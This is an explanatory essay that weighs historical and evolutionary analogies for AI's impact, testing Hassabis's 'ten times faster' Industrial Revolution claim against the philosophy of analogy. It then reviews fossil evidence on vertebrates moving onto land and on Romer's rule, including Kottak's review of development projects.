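# Historical and evolutionary analogies for the adoption of AI

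## What are these analogies, and what makes one sound?

Historical and evolutionary analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) are arguments that use an earlier transition, in human history or the history of life, to support a conclusion about AI. The usual historical cases are steam power, electricity and the factory. Evolutionary cases include the move of vertebrates from water onto land and the rise of human intelligence. Some people use these cases to forecast how fast AI will change the world, while others use them to argue about how cautiously to build and deploy it. These two purposes need separating because a case that is informative about speed may have no bearing on caution.

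Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has made both historical and evolutionary comparisons. In the summer of 2025 he told *The Guardian* that AI's effect would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution's, "and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, 2025). At Stanford in May 2026 he dropped the "maybe". In the transcript McDowell (2026) published for the university's business school, he says the change will happen "over a decade instead of a century", multiplies the two tens to get a hundred, and adds that this is probably an underestimate. By July he was hedging again, writing "perhaps 10x" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The evolutionary comparison comes from a report on the Stanford talk in the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, titled *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is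 at “species-level transition”* (2026). The phrase "species-level transition" does not appear in the business school's transcript, which software generated and editors lightly corrected.

### What "ten times faster" would have to mean

Historians commonly date the British Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840, a span of eighty years that Hassabis rounds up to a century. A transition ten times faster would take eight years. Testing whether AI's transition takes that long requires a start date, an end date and a quantity to measure between them.

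Whether the claim is true can depend entirely on when the count starts. In the Stanford talk Hassabis called AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, "maybe the start of the modern AI era". If the count starts there, the eight years ran out in 2024 and Hassabis's own decade in 2026, so the claim is already false. If it starts with the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the eight years end in late 2030 and half of them have gone. Hassabis most likely means to count from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. In May he expected AGI around 2030, which would put the end near 2038. He has since shortened the wait to two or three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. As long as the count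 starts from a future event whose expected date keeps changing, nobody can show the claim to be wrong.

The quantity being compared could be the time until most firms use the technology, the time until some fixed share of workers have changed occupation, or the growth of income per head. The Stanford Daily's paraphrase, in which the technology itself is "advancing" ten times faster, adds another. Income per head at least makes the arithmetic easy. Leaving aside the actual British figures, suppose that income per head doubles over an eighty-year transition, and that the same transition is then sped up.

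| Change in income per head | Time taken | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 80 years | 0.9% |
| Doubles | 8 years | 9% |
| Rises by ten times as much (elevenfold) | 8 years | 35% |
| Doubles ten times over (1,024-fold) | 8 years | 138% |

The second row shows "ten times faster" alone. The last two rows are both fair readings of ten times bigger *and* ten times faster. In the third row, people gain a hundred times as much income per year as in the first; in the fourth, the growth rate, compounded continuously, is a hundred times higher. For comparison, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP). In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent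 a year. So "ten times faster" falls inside the range modelled, and "hundred X", taken literally, falls far outside it.

### Capability and adoption

Much of the evidence that AI is moving quickly concerns capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. The Industrial Revolution was largely about adoption, meaning the spread of machines into use and the changes in work that this required. If we compare how fast AI's test scores rise with how fast Britain industrialized, we are comparing capability with adoption, and AI will look faster almost whatever happens.

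At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "a little bit astounded" that economists remain skeptical and ask where AI appears in GDP. He offered a partial explanation, telling the students that the labs are so busy making tools that they have barely begun to explore what even today's tools can do. Some people call this capability overhang. His colleague Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at DeepMind, wrote in a note introducing his group's research that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have improved exponentially, while the broader economy "seems almost remarkably unchanged".

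In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) attribute part of the lag to coordination. Firms compete as organizations, so an agent that is excellent at mathematics or coding on its own may change little until agents can also work together inside a firm. Imas expects the effect to appear in wages before it appears in employment or market structure. This prediction is useful because it concerns adoption and statisticians already collect wage data. A date for AGI is a forecast about capability. An economic forecast also needs an argument about how long adoption takes, and this is the step for which people most often turn to history.

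### How the argument works

Philosophers call the better-known case the source and the less-known case the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument: the source resembles the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way about life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants.

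The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book on scientific models still frames the subject, divided an analogy into three parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The positive analogy is everything the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy is every known difference between them. The neutral analogy is what people know about the source but don't yet know about the target, and the argument's conclusion always comes from this part. For steam and AI, the positive analogy includes a very wide range of uses and the replacement of a human input, which was muscle for steam and is mental work for AI. Part of the negative analogy is that a firm can copy software almost for free, while somebody had to cast, haul and fuel every steam engine. The neutral analogy includes whether businesses will reorganize around AI as slowly as mill owners did around steam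 engines.

The Industrial Revolution took about a century, so carrying its duration over to AI gives a century, not the decade in Hassabis's comparison. The factor of ten has to come from some difference between the Industrial Revolution and AI, and in these remarks Hassabis does not derive it from one. He is using the Industrial Revolution as a unit of measurement to convey size, which is legitimate but much weaker than evidence.

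John Stuart Mill thought that each similarity in an analogy makes its conclusion more probable, unless the similarity is known to be irrelevant. But it is hard to know which similarities are relevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Yet nobody would infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same color do.

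Hesse therefore required more than a count of shared features. In the source, those features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over, and the target must not lack any essential part of the source. Physicists once understood heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. Hesse held that this analogy failed when it emerged that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows. This is a disanalogy in the strict sense, a difference that bears on the conclusion drawn. Other differences do not weaken the argument. Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict, though. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the fluid's attraction to metal points, yet he inferred that points might attract lightning as well. He was right, but he did not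 rely on the list alone and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves look alike. Water in pipes doesn't look much like current in wires, but pressure relates to flow much as voltage relates to current. When people compare two cases, they tend to match up relations like these, and they prefer relations that are causally connected. But when they search their memory for a case to compare, they tend to recall one that is similar on the surface. In one experiment, participants who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* had to come up with a persuasive analogy for a new situation with the same underlying structure as one of the films. 70 percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the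 surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not.

This gives some reason to be wary of the analogies for AI that come to mind first. Someone thinking about machines that do people's jobs will remember earlier machines that did people's jobs. A closer structural match might not involve a machine at all, and few people would think of it.

Shared relations are not enough either, because a similarity can make the conclusion less likely. The astrobiologist Christopher McKay took the microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes as a reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars, which is frozen, matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so life was more likely on the warmer Mars. Similarly, if AI, like steam, requires firms to rearrange their work at great expense, that makes AI more like steam but makes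 a transformation within ten years less likely.

The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that evaluating an analogy should begin with the source. The person making the argument must state how, in the source, the shared features are linked to the feature at issue. There must also be reason to think that the same link could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Suppose the pace of industrialization depended on building and moving heavy things. AI avoids most of that because it travels over existing networks, so a much faster transition is plausible. Hassabis said at Stanford that the public gets nearly everything the frontier labs have within a few months. But if the pace depended on how long owners took to redesign their workplaces and workers took to learn new trades, quick delivery helps much less. The two accounts use the same source, target and similarities but lead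 to opposite forecasts.

No formula settles such disputes. John Norton, another philosopher of science, holds that facts about the particular case, not a general rule, justify each analogical inference, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal schema exists. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that the moon has mountains. The strength of his inference depended on the fact that light and shadow behave there as they do on Earth.

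### Suggesting, explaining, predicting

How good an analogy has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is to suggest a hypothesis, which requires only that the similarities are not plainly irrelevant and that no known difference rules the hypothesis out. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection only very slightly probable, which was enough to justify checking whether natural selection explained the facts.

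Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, observe that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular bodies to human culture, were highly social, and propose that AGI may arrive through societies of agents rather than as a single mind. That is a good reason to study groups of agents, but the summary at the head of the essay makes the stronger claim that the next intelligence explosion "will be no different". To support that claim, one would need to know what made the earlier transitions social and whether the same cause operates among agents that a company can copy and instruct at will.

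An analogy must meet a higher standard to explain a mechanism, because the same cause has to be at work in the target, and only evidence from the target can establish that. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for the patterns of musical harmonics in the lines of light that atoms emit. The analogy guided research for years, but quantum theory later showed that the lines have a different origin.

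An analogy needs the strongest support when it is used to predict a date or a size. Engineers can predict the stress in a twisted beam by measuring water in a system of pipes, because they know that equations of the same form govern both. Nobody has such equations for steam and AI, so forecasters usually rely on a reference class, a set of past cases that they treat as similar enough to give a base rate for the new one. For instance, they might look at how many decades it took earlier general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions, to raise productivity. Pooling cases reduces the effect of any unusual one, but the forecaster still has to choose which cases to include. In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that AGI is not comparable with the internet or mobile phones and is more akin to electricity or fire. That choice matters because base rates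 drawn from the internet and from fire would differ by many thousands of years.

"Species-level transition" is harder to assess than "ten times faster" because it doesn't specify which feature of a species AI is supposed to share. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* recommends narrower comparisons, such as saying that this aspect of AI is like X, or that this type of system, used in this way, is like X. The essay accepts that some future AI may well resemble an individual creature with its own goals, but not that most powerful AI therefore will. It also notes that the electronic computer was named after the human computers whose job it eliminated. Someone who used that job to predict the machine's effects would have foreseen the lost jobs but missed nearly everything else.

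Three questions, then, for any analogy between AI and an earlier transition:

1. **Which mechanism do the two cases share?** The answer should name a cause that produced the outcome in the source, and give evidence that the same cause operates in AI. "Both were revolutionary" names no cause.

2. **Which difference would break the inference?** Someone who relies on the analogy should be able to say in advance what finding would make them give it up. If cheap copying removes whatever slowed the spread of steam, for example, then steam's timetable is no guide to AI's.

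3. **How was the case chosen?** Surface likeness brings some cases to mind ahead of better ones, and it is easy to pick a case for its ending. The chooser's position matters too. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* traces the early, admiring metaphors for chatbots mainly to technology companies and enthusiasts, and the later, harsher ones mainly to critical scholars, teachers and students. The remedy is to ask which other cases fit the same description, including those that ended differently, and how forecasts from such cases have fared.

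## What happened when vertebrates moved onto land?

Today's land vertebrates descend from lobe-finned fish, whose fins join the body by a fleshy stalk with bones inside. Vertebrates moved onto land during the Devonian period, about 419 to 359 million years ago, and the Carboniferous period that followed. Plants and arthropods already lived there. A tetrapod is a vertebrate with four limbs, or one descended from an animal that had them, so snakes and whales count. A tetrapod could therefore spend its whole life in water. Much of the research concerns whether limbs or life on land came first, and by how long.

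### The fossils in order

*Eusthenopteron*, a fish that lived about 385 million years ago, had one bone at the base of each front fin and two beyond it, the same arrangement as in a human arm. From the outside it looked like any other fish. *Tiktaalik*, which Edward Daeschler, Neil Shubin and Farish Jenkins described in 2006, comes from rocks about 375 million years old in Arctic Canada. It had the scales, gills and fin rays of a fish, but also a flat head with the eyes on top, a neck, and front fins strong enough to prop up its chest.

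*Acanthostega* and *Ichthyostega* lived in what is now Greenland about 365 million years ago, and both had digits instead of fin rays on their limbs. *Acanthostega* had eight digits on each front limb, internal gills, a tail fin, and limbs poorly built for carrying weight. *Ichthyostega* was sturdier, with heavy shoulders and broad overlapping ribs. In 2012 Stephanie Pierce, Jennifer Clack and John Hutchinson modeled its joints on a computer and found that its hind limbs could not rotate enough to step like a salamander's. *Ichthyostega* probably hauled itself along on its front limbs.

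Tetrapod fossils are then scarce for fifteen to twenty million years, which paleontologists call Romer's gap. Garza, Catlos and colleagues (2025), in *New U-Pb constraints and geochemistry of the East Kirkton Quarry, Scotland*, place it at roughly 360 to 345 million years ago. They list the competing explanations: a colder climate after the mass extinction that ended the Devonian, low oxygen, or simply a shortage of fossils from the right kinds of rock.

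The animals are much more varied after the gap. The East Kirkton quarry has yielded seven named tetrapods with very different bodies, a diversity not seen again for some 25 million years, according to *A Mississippian (early Carboniferous) tetrapod showing early diversification of the hindlimbs*. The oldest undisputed skeletons of amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals) come from Nova Scotia. *Early adaptation to eolian sand dunes by basal amniotes* dates them to about 314 million years ago, while other researchers prefer 319 million.

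Most of these animals are side branches, and they probably do not form a line of ancestors and descendants. A fossil's date therefore shows only that its features existed by then, and those features may have evolved much earlier.

### Footprints older than any skeleton

In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues reported tracks about 390 million years old from a quarry at Zachełmie in Poland. Tracks on Valentia Island in Ireland are about 385 million years old. Both sets are older than *Tiktaalik*, the most famous fishlike intermediate, and the Polish ones are about 15 million years older than any tetrapod skeleton. If tetrapods made the tracks, then animals with digits existed before *Tiktaalik*, and it was a late survivor of an older type.

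Spencer Lucas disputed this in 2015, arguing that the Polish marks were more likely fish nests or feeding traces. Living lungfish also complicate the identification, because they can leave trackways when they cross land. *Trackways Produced by Lungfish During Terrestrial Locomotion* notes that people would be unlikely to predict their movements from their anatomy alone. However, *Non-marine palaeoenvironment associated to the earliest tetrapod tracks* describes the Zachełmie prints as having digits and distinct sole pads, which the fins of lobe-finned fish lacked. No one has found a tetrapod bone at either site.

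Another set of footprints has moved the dates more than any other recent find. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) describes a slab of sandstone that two amateurs found on a riverbank in Victoria, Australia. An animal perhaps 80 centimeters long had walked across it on five-toed feet with hooked claws, without dragging its belly or tail. The rock is probably between 359 and 354 million years old. Claws are nearly universal in amniotes and unknown in their close extinct relatives, so Long and colleagues identify the animal as an early reptile or a close relative of one. That identification dates amniotes at least 35 million years earlier than the skeletons do.

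It also pushes back the earlier branches of the tree. From genetic differences between living animals, biologists estimate that tetrapods split from lungfish 408 million years ago, amniotes from amphibians 352 million years ago, and reptiles from mammals 319 million years ago. These dates depend on the fossils used to calibrate them, but the proportions between them are more reliable. The amphibian split is 37 percent of the way back from the reptile–mammal split to the lungfish split (33 million years out of 89). Long and colleagues kept that proportion but moved the reptile–mammal split to 359 million years ago and the lungfish split to 415 million, which puts the amphibian split at about 380 million years ago, close to the age of *Tiktaalik*. They present this date as a thought experiment and as the middle of a wide range.

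The tetrapod crown group consists of the last common ancestor of living amphibians and amniotes, plus all of that ancestor's descendants. Limbed animals that branched off earlier, such as *Acanthostega*, are stem tetrapods. The new timetable puts the crown group's origin well before the extinction at the end of the Devonian, whereas many had thought it arose in the aftermath. The paleontologist Steven Salisbury told Scientific American that the implications are important "if the tracks have been interpreted the right way" (*Newly Discovered Fossil Tracks May Rewrite Early History of Reptiles*).

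One reason for caution appeared in September 2026, when Ben Igielman, Xavier Jenkins and colleagues reclassified *Westlothiana lizziae*, or "Lizzie". This skeleton from East Kirkton, less than 20 centimeters long, had ranked for three decades among the oldest reptiles or near-reptiles. The team scanned it with X-rays from a particle accelerator in Grenoble and found bony gill arches, with grooves for the artery that carries blood to the gills, and a palate covered in tiny toothlike points. They now class it as a stem tetrapod, far from the amniotes on the evolutionary tree. Jeremia (2026), in *Synchrotron scans of Lizzie, a famous Scottish fossil*, reports that the team's first draft kept it on the amniote branch until a reviewer objected.

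The tips of Lizzie's toes look strikingly like claws, according to SciTechDaily's *This 345-Million-Year-Old Fossil Fooled Scientists for Decades* (2026). If an animal with gills could have such feet, claw marks are weaker evidence of an amniote than they seemed in 2025. They are still some evidence, and the Australian tracks also resemble later reptile tracks in how the toes fan out and the claw marks bend sideways.

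The age of Lizzie's quarry is also in question. Garza and colleagues dated zircon crystals from the rock and found that it is at most 341 million years old, give or take 3 million. Earlier estimates ranged from 330 to 336 million years, and they could still be correct because the new date is only a maximum.

### What land demanded

Water supports a fish's weight. On land the skeleton has to support it, which requires a spine that doesn't sag and hind limbs connected to the spine through the pelvis. A fish's hind fins mostly keep its body from rolling and aren't connected to the spine. *Tetrapod-like pelvic girdle in a walking cavefish* describes a strong link between spine and ground as essential for upright walking.

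Many Devonian fish already had lungs, so taking in oxygen on land was probably easier than getting rid of carbon dioxide, which escapes readily into water through gills and skin but much more slowly into air. Large early tetrapods seem to have released most of their carbon dioxide through internal gills. They filled their lungs by pumping air with the mouth, as frogs do, a method that works best with a broad, flat head on a short neck. The ancestors of amniotes came to breathe by moving their ribs instead, which let their lungs remove carbon dioxide as well as take in oxygen.

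*Decoupled phenotypic constraints framed by respiratory adaptation* (Yu, Xu and Benson, 2026) tested how much this mattered by fitting models of evolution to 344 fossil species. Skull shape varied far more among animals with the long, curved ribs that this kind of breathing needs. Body size followed a similar pattern. The group that probably gave rise to modern amphibians relied heavily on breathing through the skin, and its body size stayed near a small optimum. A lineage that strayed from that optimum would be expected to return halfway in about 6 million years, compared with 19 to 25 million on the amniote side. The largest living amphibian weighs about 11 kilograms, and the largest amniote, a whale, weighs about 180 tonnes.

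Feeding had to change because most fish suck in prey with a gulp of water. Air is roughly 800 times less dense than water, so an animal on land has to bring its jaws to the food and bite. Some living fish can do this, and *Terrestrial capture of prey by the reedfish* treats one of them as a model for how early tetrapods might have done it. Plant-eating came later, though sooner than paleontologists used to think. The Field Museum (2026) announced that scans of an early relative of the amniotes revealed an extra set of teeth for crushing and grinding, including some on the roof of the mouth.

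Sound passes easily from water into a fish because the fish's body is about as dense as the water. In air, most sound bounces off an animal's body. Many land animals hear airborne sound with the help of an eardrum and a light bone that carries its vibrations to the inner ear. In fish, the same bone helps brace the jaw, and in *Acanthostega* it was still a thick strut that could have done little for hearing in air. Eardrums evolved many millions of years later, and more than once.

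Vertebrates on land also risked drying out. Skin and eggs can lose water, which is why most amphibians still breed in water or damp places. Amniote eggs have a membrane that keeps the embryo from drying out, which allowed amniotes to live well away from water.

In June 2026 Jason Pardo, Arjan Mann and colleagues described hatchlings of embolomeres, crocodile-like tetrapods that could grow to more than ten feet. The hatchlings were a few centimeters long and had none of a tadpole's frilly external gills. The team also found no true metamorphosis in the other early species it examined. These findings challenge the long-held textbook assumption that the first land vertebrates hatched as tadpoles and then changed shape, as frogs do. Pardo says the tadpole story is now "dust in the wind" in the Field Museum's *Fossilized babies of ancient crocodile-like predators uproot scientists’ understanding*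 (2026). But the fossils are only about 308 million years old, according to *A textbook assumption about early land vertebrates may be wrong* (Bennett, 2026). That is some 80 million years after the Polish tracks, so any conclusion about the first tetrapods depends on where these animals belong in the family tree.

### Romer's ponds and limbs that evolved in water

Romer gave the best-known explanation for why limbs evolved. Many early tetrapod fossils came from red sediments, which geologists of the time took as a sign of seasonal drought. From the 1930s on, Romer argued that Devonian fish lived in pools that shrank in the dry season. A fish with stout fins might crawl from a drying pool to the next, while one with ordinary fins would die. Selection would favor stronger limbs because they kept the animal in water, and life on land would follow as a by-product. Others later generalized the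 idea as Romer's rule, the proposal that many major evolutionary changes first helped organisms continue an old way of life.

The drying-pond hypothesis has several weaknesses. Red sediments can also form in wet climates. Some living fish cross land, but African lungfish survive droughts by burrowing into the mud. The most damaging evidence came from *Acanthostega*. If Romer was right, limbs should have been able to bear weight on land from early on, because they evolved for crawling. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Clack and Michael Coates used new skeletons to show that *Acanthostega* had a fish's gills and tail, and that its limbs had well-formed digits but were better suited to paddling than to crawling.

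Most paleontologists now think that limbs with digits evolved in water. *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates* (2026) calls this the "limb before terrestriality" hypothesis. Animals could have used these limbs in water to push off from the bottom, move through dense plants, or hold their heads at the surface to breathe.

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word exaptation in 1982 for cases like this, in which a trait that evolved for one use later takes on another. Lungs are another example, since they helped fish survive in water short of oxygen long before any vertebrate lived on land. So is the hearing bone that began as a brace for the jaw. Exaptation involves no foresight, because selection cannot prepare an animal for a place where it doesn't yet live. The trait also has to change to suit its new use. The jaw brace, for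 example, had to shrink and come loose before it was much use for hearing in air.

Some evidence still fits Romer's picture. *Ichthyostega* and an unnamed tetrapod from Pennsylvania have upper-arm bones that are more primitive than those of *Acanthostega* but seem built to carry weight, which suggests that some ability on land came early. Researchers who studied the setting of the Zachełmie tracks concluded that the animals lived among short-lived lakes, where limbs would have been useful both in the shallows and out of the water. That landscape is fairly similar to the one Romer had in mind.

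### How good the first limbs were, and how fast they changed

Blake Dickson, Stephanie Pierce and colleagues (2020) tried to determine what early limbs could do by studying one bone, the humerus, or upper arm bone. It fossilizes well, and lobe-finned fish and early tetrapods all have one. The team made three-dimensional models of 40 fossil humeri and measured six traits that affect movement, including relative length, a proxy for stride length, and strength under simulated loads.

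They then calculated which combinations of traits would work best for swimming and which for walking on land. The results can be drawn as landscapes in which height represents performance. According to Harvard University's *Water-to-land transition in early tetrapods* (2020), the earliest tetrapods, which had an L-shaped humerus, clustered at the foot of the slope towards good walking, so they could probably move on land, but badly. The study's abstract, which Novataxa (2020) reproduces, dates effective walking to the crown group, after the L-shaped bone had disappeared. Pierce and Dickson suggest that the need to feed in water limited the evolution of the limbs until then.

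*Evolution of forelimb musculoskeletal function across the fish-to-tetrapod transition* examines the muscles and joints of the entire forelimb rather than a single bone, and its results are somewhat different. *Acanthostega* and the later *Pederpes* had stiff shoulders and extra power for pulling the limb backward, a combination that no living fish or tetrapod has. It may have suited walking while partly submerged. If so, these animals were reasonably good at a way of moving that few vertebrates use now. Dickson's team, by contrast, found no separate performance peak for them.

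Simões and Pierce (2021), in *Sustained high rates of morphological evolution during the rise of tetrapods*, used a statistical method adapted from epidemiology to estimate together when lineages branched and how fast their anatomy changed. According to Popular Science's *Our four-legged ancestors evolved from sea to land astonishingly quickly*, they put the origin of tetrapods at about 390 million years ago, with only six million years separating the first tetrapods from their ancestors. The skull changed fastest. The eyes moved from the sides to the top of the head, and a passage opened between the nose and mouth.

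Simões and Pierce used footprints to calibrate the model, so the early date does not independently support the Polish tracks. Including the footprints shifted the estimated origins of major groups by up to 25 million years. If fish made the Polish tracks, the date of 390 million years loses much of its basis, and the six-million-year figure may change too.

Marcello Ruta and Matthew Wills compared fossil fins with early limbs and found that the limbs were no more varied in structure than the fins, according to the University of Bath's *Evolutionary leap from fins to legs was surprisingly simple* (2016). Biologists had generally expected a new kind of limb in a new environment to produce a burst of new forms. Wills suggests that a leg can take only a limited number of shapes because it must both support the body and walk. Ruta and Wills measured anatomical variety, not the number of species,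 but Simões and Pierce found little net increase in species either. Bodies changed quickly along one line of descent without much branching.

Simões and Pierce attribute the scarcity of tetrapod fossils to a scarcity of species. Long and colleagues disagree, noting that every new Devonian site with tetrapods has produced at least one new kind, whereas some fish turn up at site after site. That pattern suggests there were many tetrapods with small ranges, most of them still undiscovered. More digging could settle the disagreement, since finding already known tetrapods at new sites would strengthen the case for low diversity.

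### Living fish that leave the water

Unlike fossils, experiments on living fish can show how a life out of water affects the body. Emily Standen, Trina Du and Hans Larsson (2014) raised 111 young bichirs on land for eight months and compared them with others raised in water. Bichirs are African fish with lungs and stout front fins. The land group lived in tanks with a few millimeters of water and a mist to keep them damp. When walking, the fish raised on land held their heads higher, planted their fins closer to their bodies and slipped less. Their shoulder bones had also grown differently, leaving more room for the head and fins to move, much as in the fossil sequence from fish to early tetrapod.

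Both groups of fish in this experiment had the same kinds of genes, so the differences in their bodies came from the conditions they grew up in, not from evolution. This ability to develop differently in different conditions is called developmental plasticity. Standen and colleagues proposed that plasticity might have helped the first fish ashore to survive, and that selection could later have made the useful changes hereditary. The second step remains a hypothesis, and bichirs are only distant relatives of the lobe-finned fish. Later work has found plasticity in other organs too. *Plastic loss of motile cilia in the gills of Polypterus* (Kimura, Nakamuta and Nikaido, 2023) found that the tiny beating hairs on bichirs' gills disappear when the fish grow up on land.

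Amphibious fish are not rare. Terry Ord and Georgina Cooke (2016) surveyed reports of fish behavior and found amphibious species in 33 families of living fish. Many of these families must have become amphibious independently. Fish vary widely in how well they move on land and how much time they spend there. *Coordinated terrestrial locomotion in California grunion (Leuresthes tenuis)* describes a range from fish that only thrash when stranded, through those that flip themselves into the air with the tail, to specialists that make directed jumps. Mudskippers spend most of their time on mudflats and feed there. Yet only one lineage of fish, the one that led to tetrapods, has produced vertebrates that live entirely on land.

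Incumbents, organisms already established in a niche, may be the reason, because they make it harder for others to enter. The first tetrapods ashore in the Devonian met no other land vertebrates, so a slow, clumsy walker could find food and survive long enough to leave descendants that walked better. A mudskipper that ventured further inland today would probably die, because it would meet lizards, birds and rats that move faster and don't need to stay wet. Mammals are a well-known parallel. They stayed mostly small while dinosaurs occupied the niches for large land animals, and produced giants only after the extinction 66 million years ago.

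The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test on fish, because no large, habitable landmass is free of land vertebrates. There are also rival explanations. Many amphibious fish have no lungs and breathe through gills, skin or the lining of the mouth, all of which must stay moist. Their fins lack the sturdy inner bones from which limbs developed. They may also not have had enough time. Some blennies, small fish that hop about on coastal rocks, are already so agile on land that Ord suspects in *How fish got onto land, and stayed there* (2020) that "they might not be able to go back".

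### How long it took

The length of the transition depends on what one counts as its beginning and end.

| Measure | Dates (millions of years ago) | Length (millions of years) |
|---|---|---|
| From fishlike ancestors to the first tetrapods, in Simões and Pierce's model | ends about 390 | 6 |
| From the oldest tracks to the crown group, which could walk well | 390 to about 380 (Long and colleagues' estimate) or about 340 (skeletons) | 10 to 50 |
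| Steady growth in the variety of body sizes, from Yu and colleagues | 370 to 310 | 60 |
| From the oldest tracks to the first amniotes | 390 to about 355 (tracks) or 319–314 (skeletons) | 35 to 76 |

The two disputed sets of footprints affect the last row most. Accepting both the Polish and the Australian tracks gives 35 million years between the first tetrapods and the first amniotes. Rejecting both gives 56 to 61 million years, measured from the oldest tetrapod skeletons, about 375 million years old, to the oldest amniote skeletons, from Nova Scotia.

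Paleontologists also disagree about what determined the pace of the move onto land. The older view is that the extinction at the end of the Devonian wiped out archaic tetrapods and made room for modern groups, which then moved onto land. Long and colleagues argue that most of those groups must already have existed, although the extinction may have removed many of their competitors. Yu and colleagues' measurements fit this second view better, since the variety of body sizes began to grow before the extinction and kept growing through it.

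## What does the move onto land suggest about adopting AI?

The best-known general lesson from the early tetrapods is Romer's rule, that big changes often begin as a way to carry on as before. If the rule applies to AI, firms will first use AI to keep doing what they already do, and larger, mostly unplanned changes will follow. Anthropologists have applied the rule to people since the 1960s, and their evidence is more useful here than the fossils.

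### Where the rule came from

The idea that fish left drying ponds is older than Romer's work. Black (2009), in *The Little Fish That Could*, points to a 1917 textbook by Richard Swan Lull, who wrote that "the most ambitious among the lung-breathers" left the water because they were not content there. Romer dropped ambition from the explanation. In *Aquatic Adaptation in Reptiles* (1974), he concluded that a meat-eating animal would have gained almost nothing by going ashore in the Devonian, when the only known prey on land was tiny springtails and a few relatives of centipedes. Amphibians living there, he wrote, "might admire the scenery; but they would surely starve to death". Insects became plentiful only late in the Carboniferous.

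Romer also had a way to test the idea. If limbs had evolved for exploring land, later amphibians should have kept or improved them. Instead, as coal swamps spread and droughts mattered less, most groups' limbs shrank, and some lost them altogether. By the Triassic, amphibians called metoposaurs had legs too small to support them out of water, and a great many died together in what is now New Mexico when their pools dried up.

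This counts against the idea that limbs evolved for life on land. It does not show that drying ponds produced them, because limbs that animals used to push through water plants could also have shrunk once they became less useful. The geologist Gregory Retallack found in 2011 that the transitional fossils consistently occur with humid woodland soils, not with drying ponds or deserts, according to the University of Oregon's *A new theory emerges for where some fish became four-limbed creatures*.

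The linguist Charles Hockett and the anthropologist Robert Ascher named the rule in 1964, in an article on human origins, *The Human Revolution*. Public Anthropology's *Current Anthropology 1964* summarizes their account, in which East African forest thinned into savanna and our ancestors had to carry food across open ground between groves. Using their hands to carry things favored walking upright and left their mouths free for chatter, from which language later developed. On this account, upright walking began as a way to keep living among trees. The commentator Frank Livingstone objected that Hockett and Ascher had imagined an unspecialized ape that was "just waiting around for its turn to evolve".

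### Sixty-eight development projects

The anthropologist Conrad Kottak applied the rule to planned technological change. In *Culture and "Economic Development"* (1990), he reviewed the World Bank's files on 68 completed rural development projects. He judged how well each one suited the local culture before he looked up its economic rate of return. Projects that suited the culture returned 19 percent on average, and the rest returned less than 9 percent. Kottak blames the poor results on "overinnovation". In his view, the people a project is meant to help usually want to change "just enough to maintain what they have".

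Projects that repaired or extended existing irrigation systems did better than projects that built new ones. In South Asia, planners expected rice farmers to grow onions and chilies as well. The new crops needed the most labor when the rice did, so the farmers tended the rice and the project failed. In Papua New Guinea, people who had moved to a palm oil settlement spent their profits on visits and ceremonies back home. Kottak compares these settlers with Romer's amphibians, which used their new legs to get back to water.

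Judging cultural fit before looking at the returns was sensible, but it can't have removed all bias. Anyone who read in a file that local people had torn down a ranch's fences and rustled its cattle could tell how the project went. Kottak also accepts that the irrigation result has economic causes, since somebody had already paid for the older canals. Some of the gap between 19 and 9 percent may therefore come from lower costs rather than culture.

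A more basic objection is that Romer's rule can be fitted to almost any change after the fact. Whatever survives a change has kept something, and anyone can call that the old way of life. Kottak considers the rule compatible even with social revolutions that redistribute land, as long as smallholders can go on working their traditional fields. In Romer's original example, fish came out of the water before they had legs, according to Scientific American's *Getting a Leg Up on Land*. Most paleontologists now think the legs came first. Yet KTWU's *Crawling Out of the Water Was an Evolutionary Accident*, a television transcript, still describes the traits as having possibly evolved so that our ancestors could "stay fish". Neither sequence is much evidence for the rule if the rule fits both.

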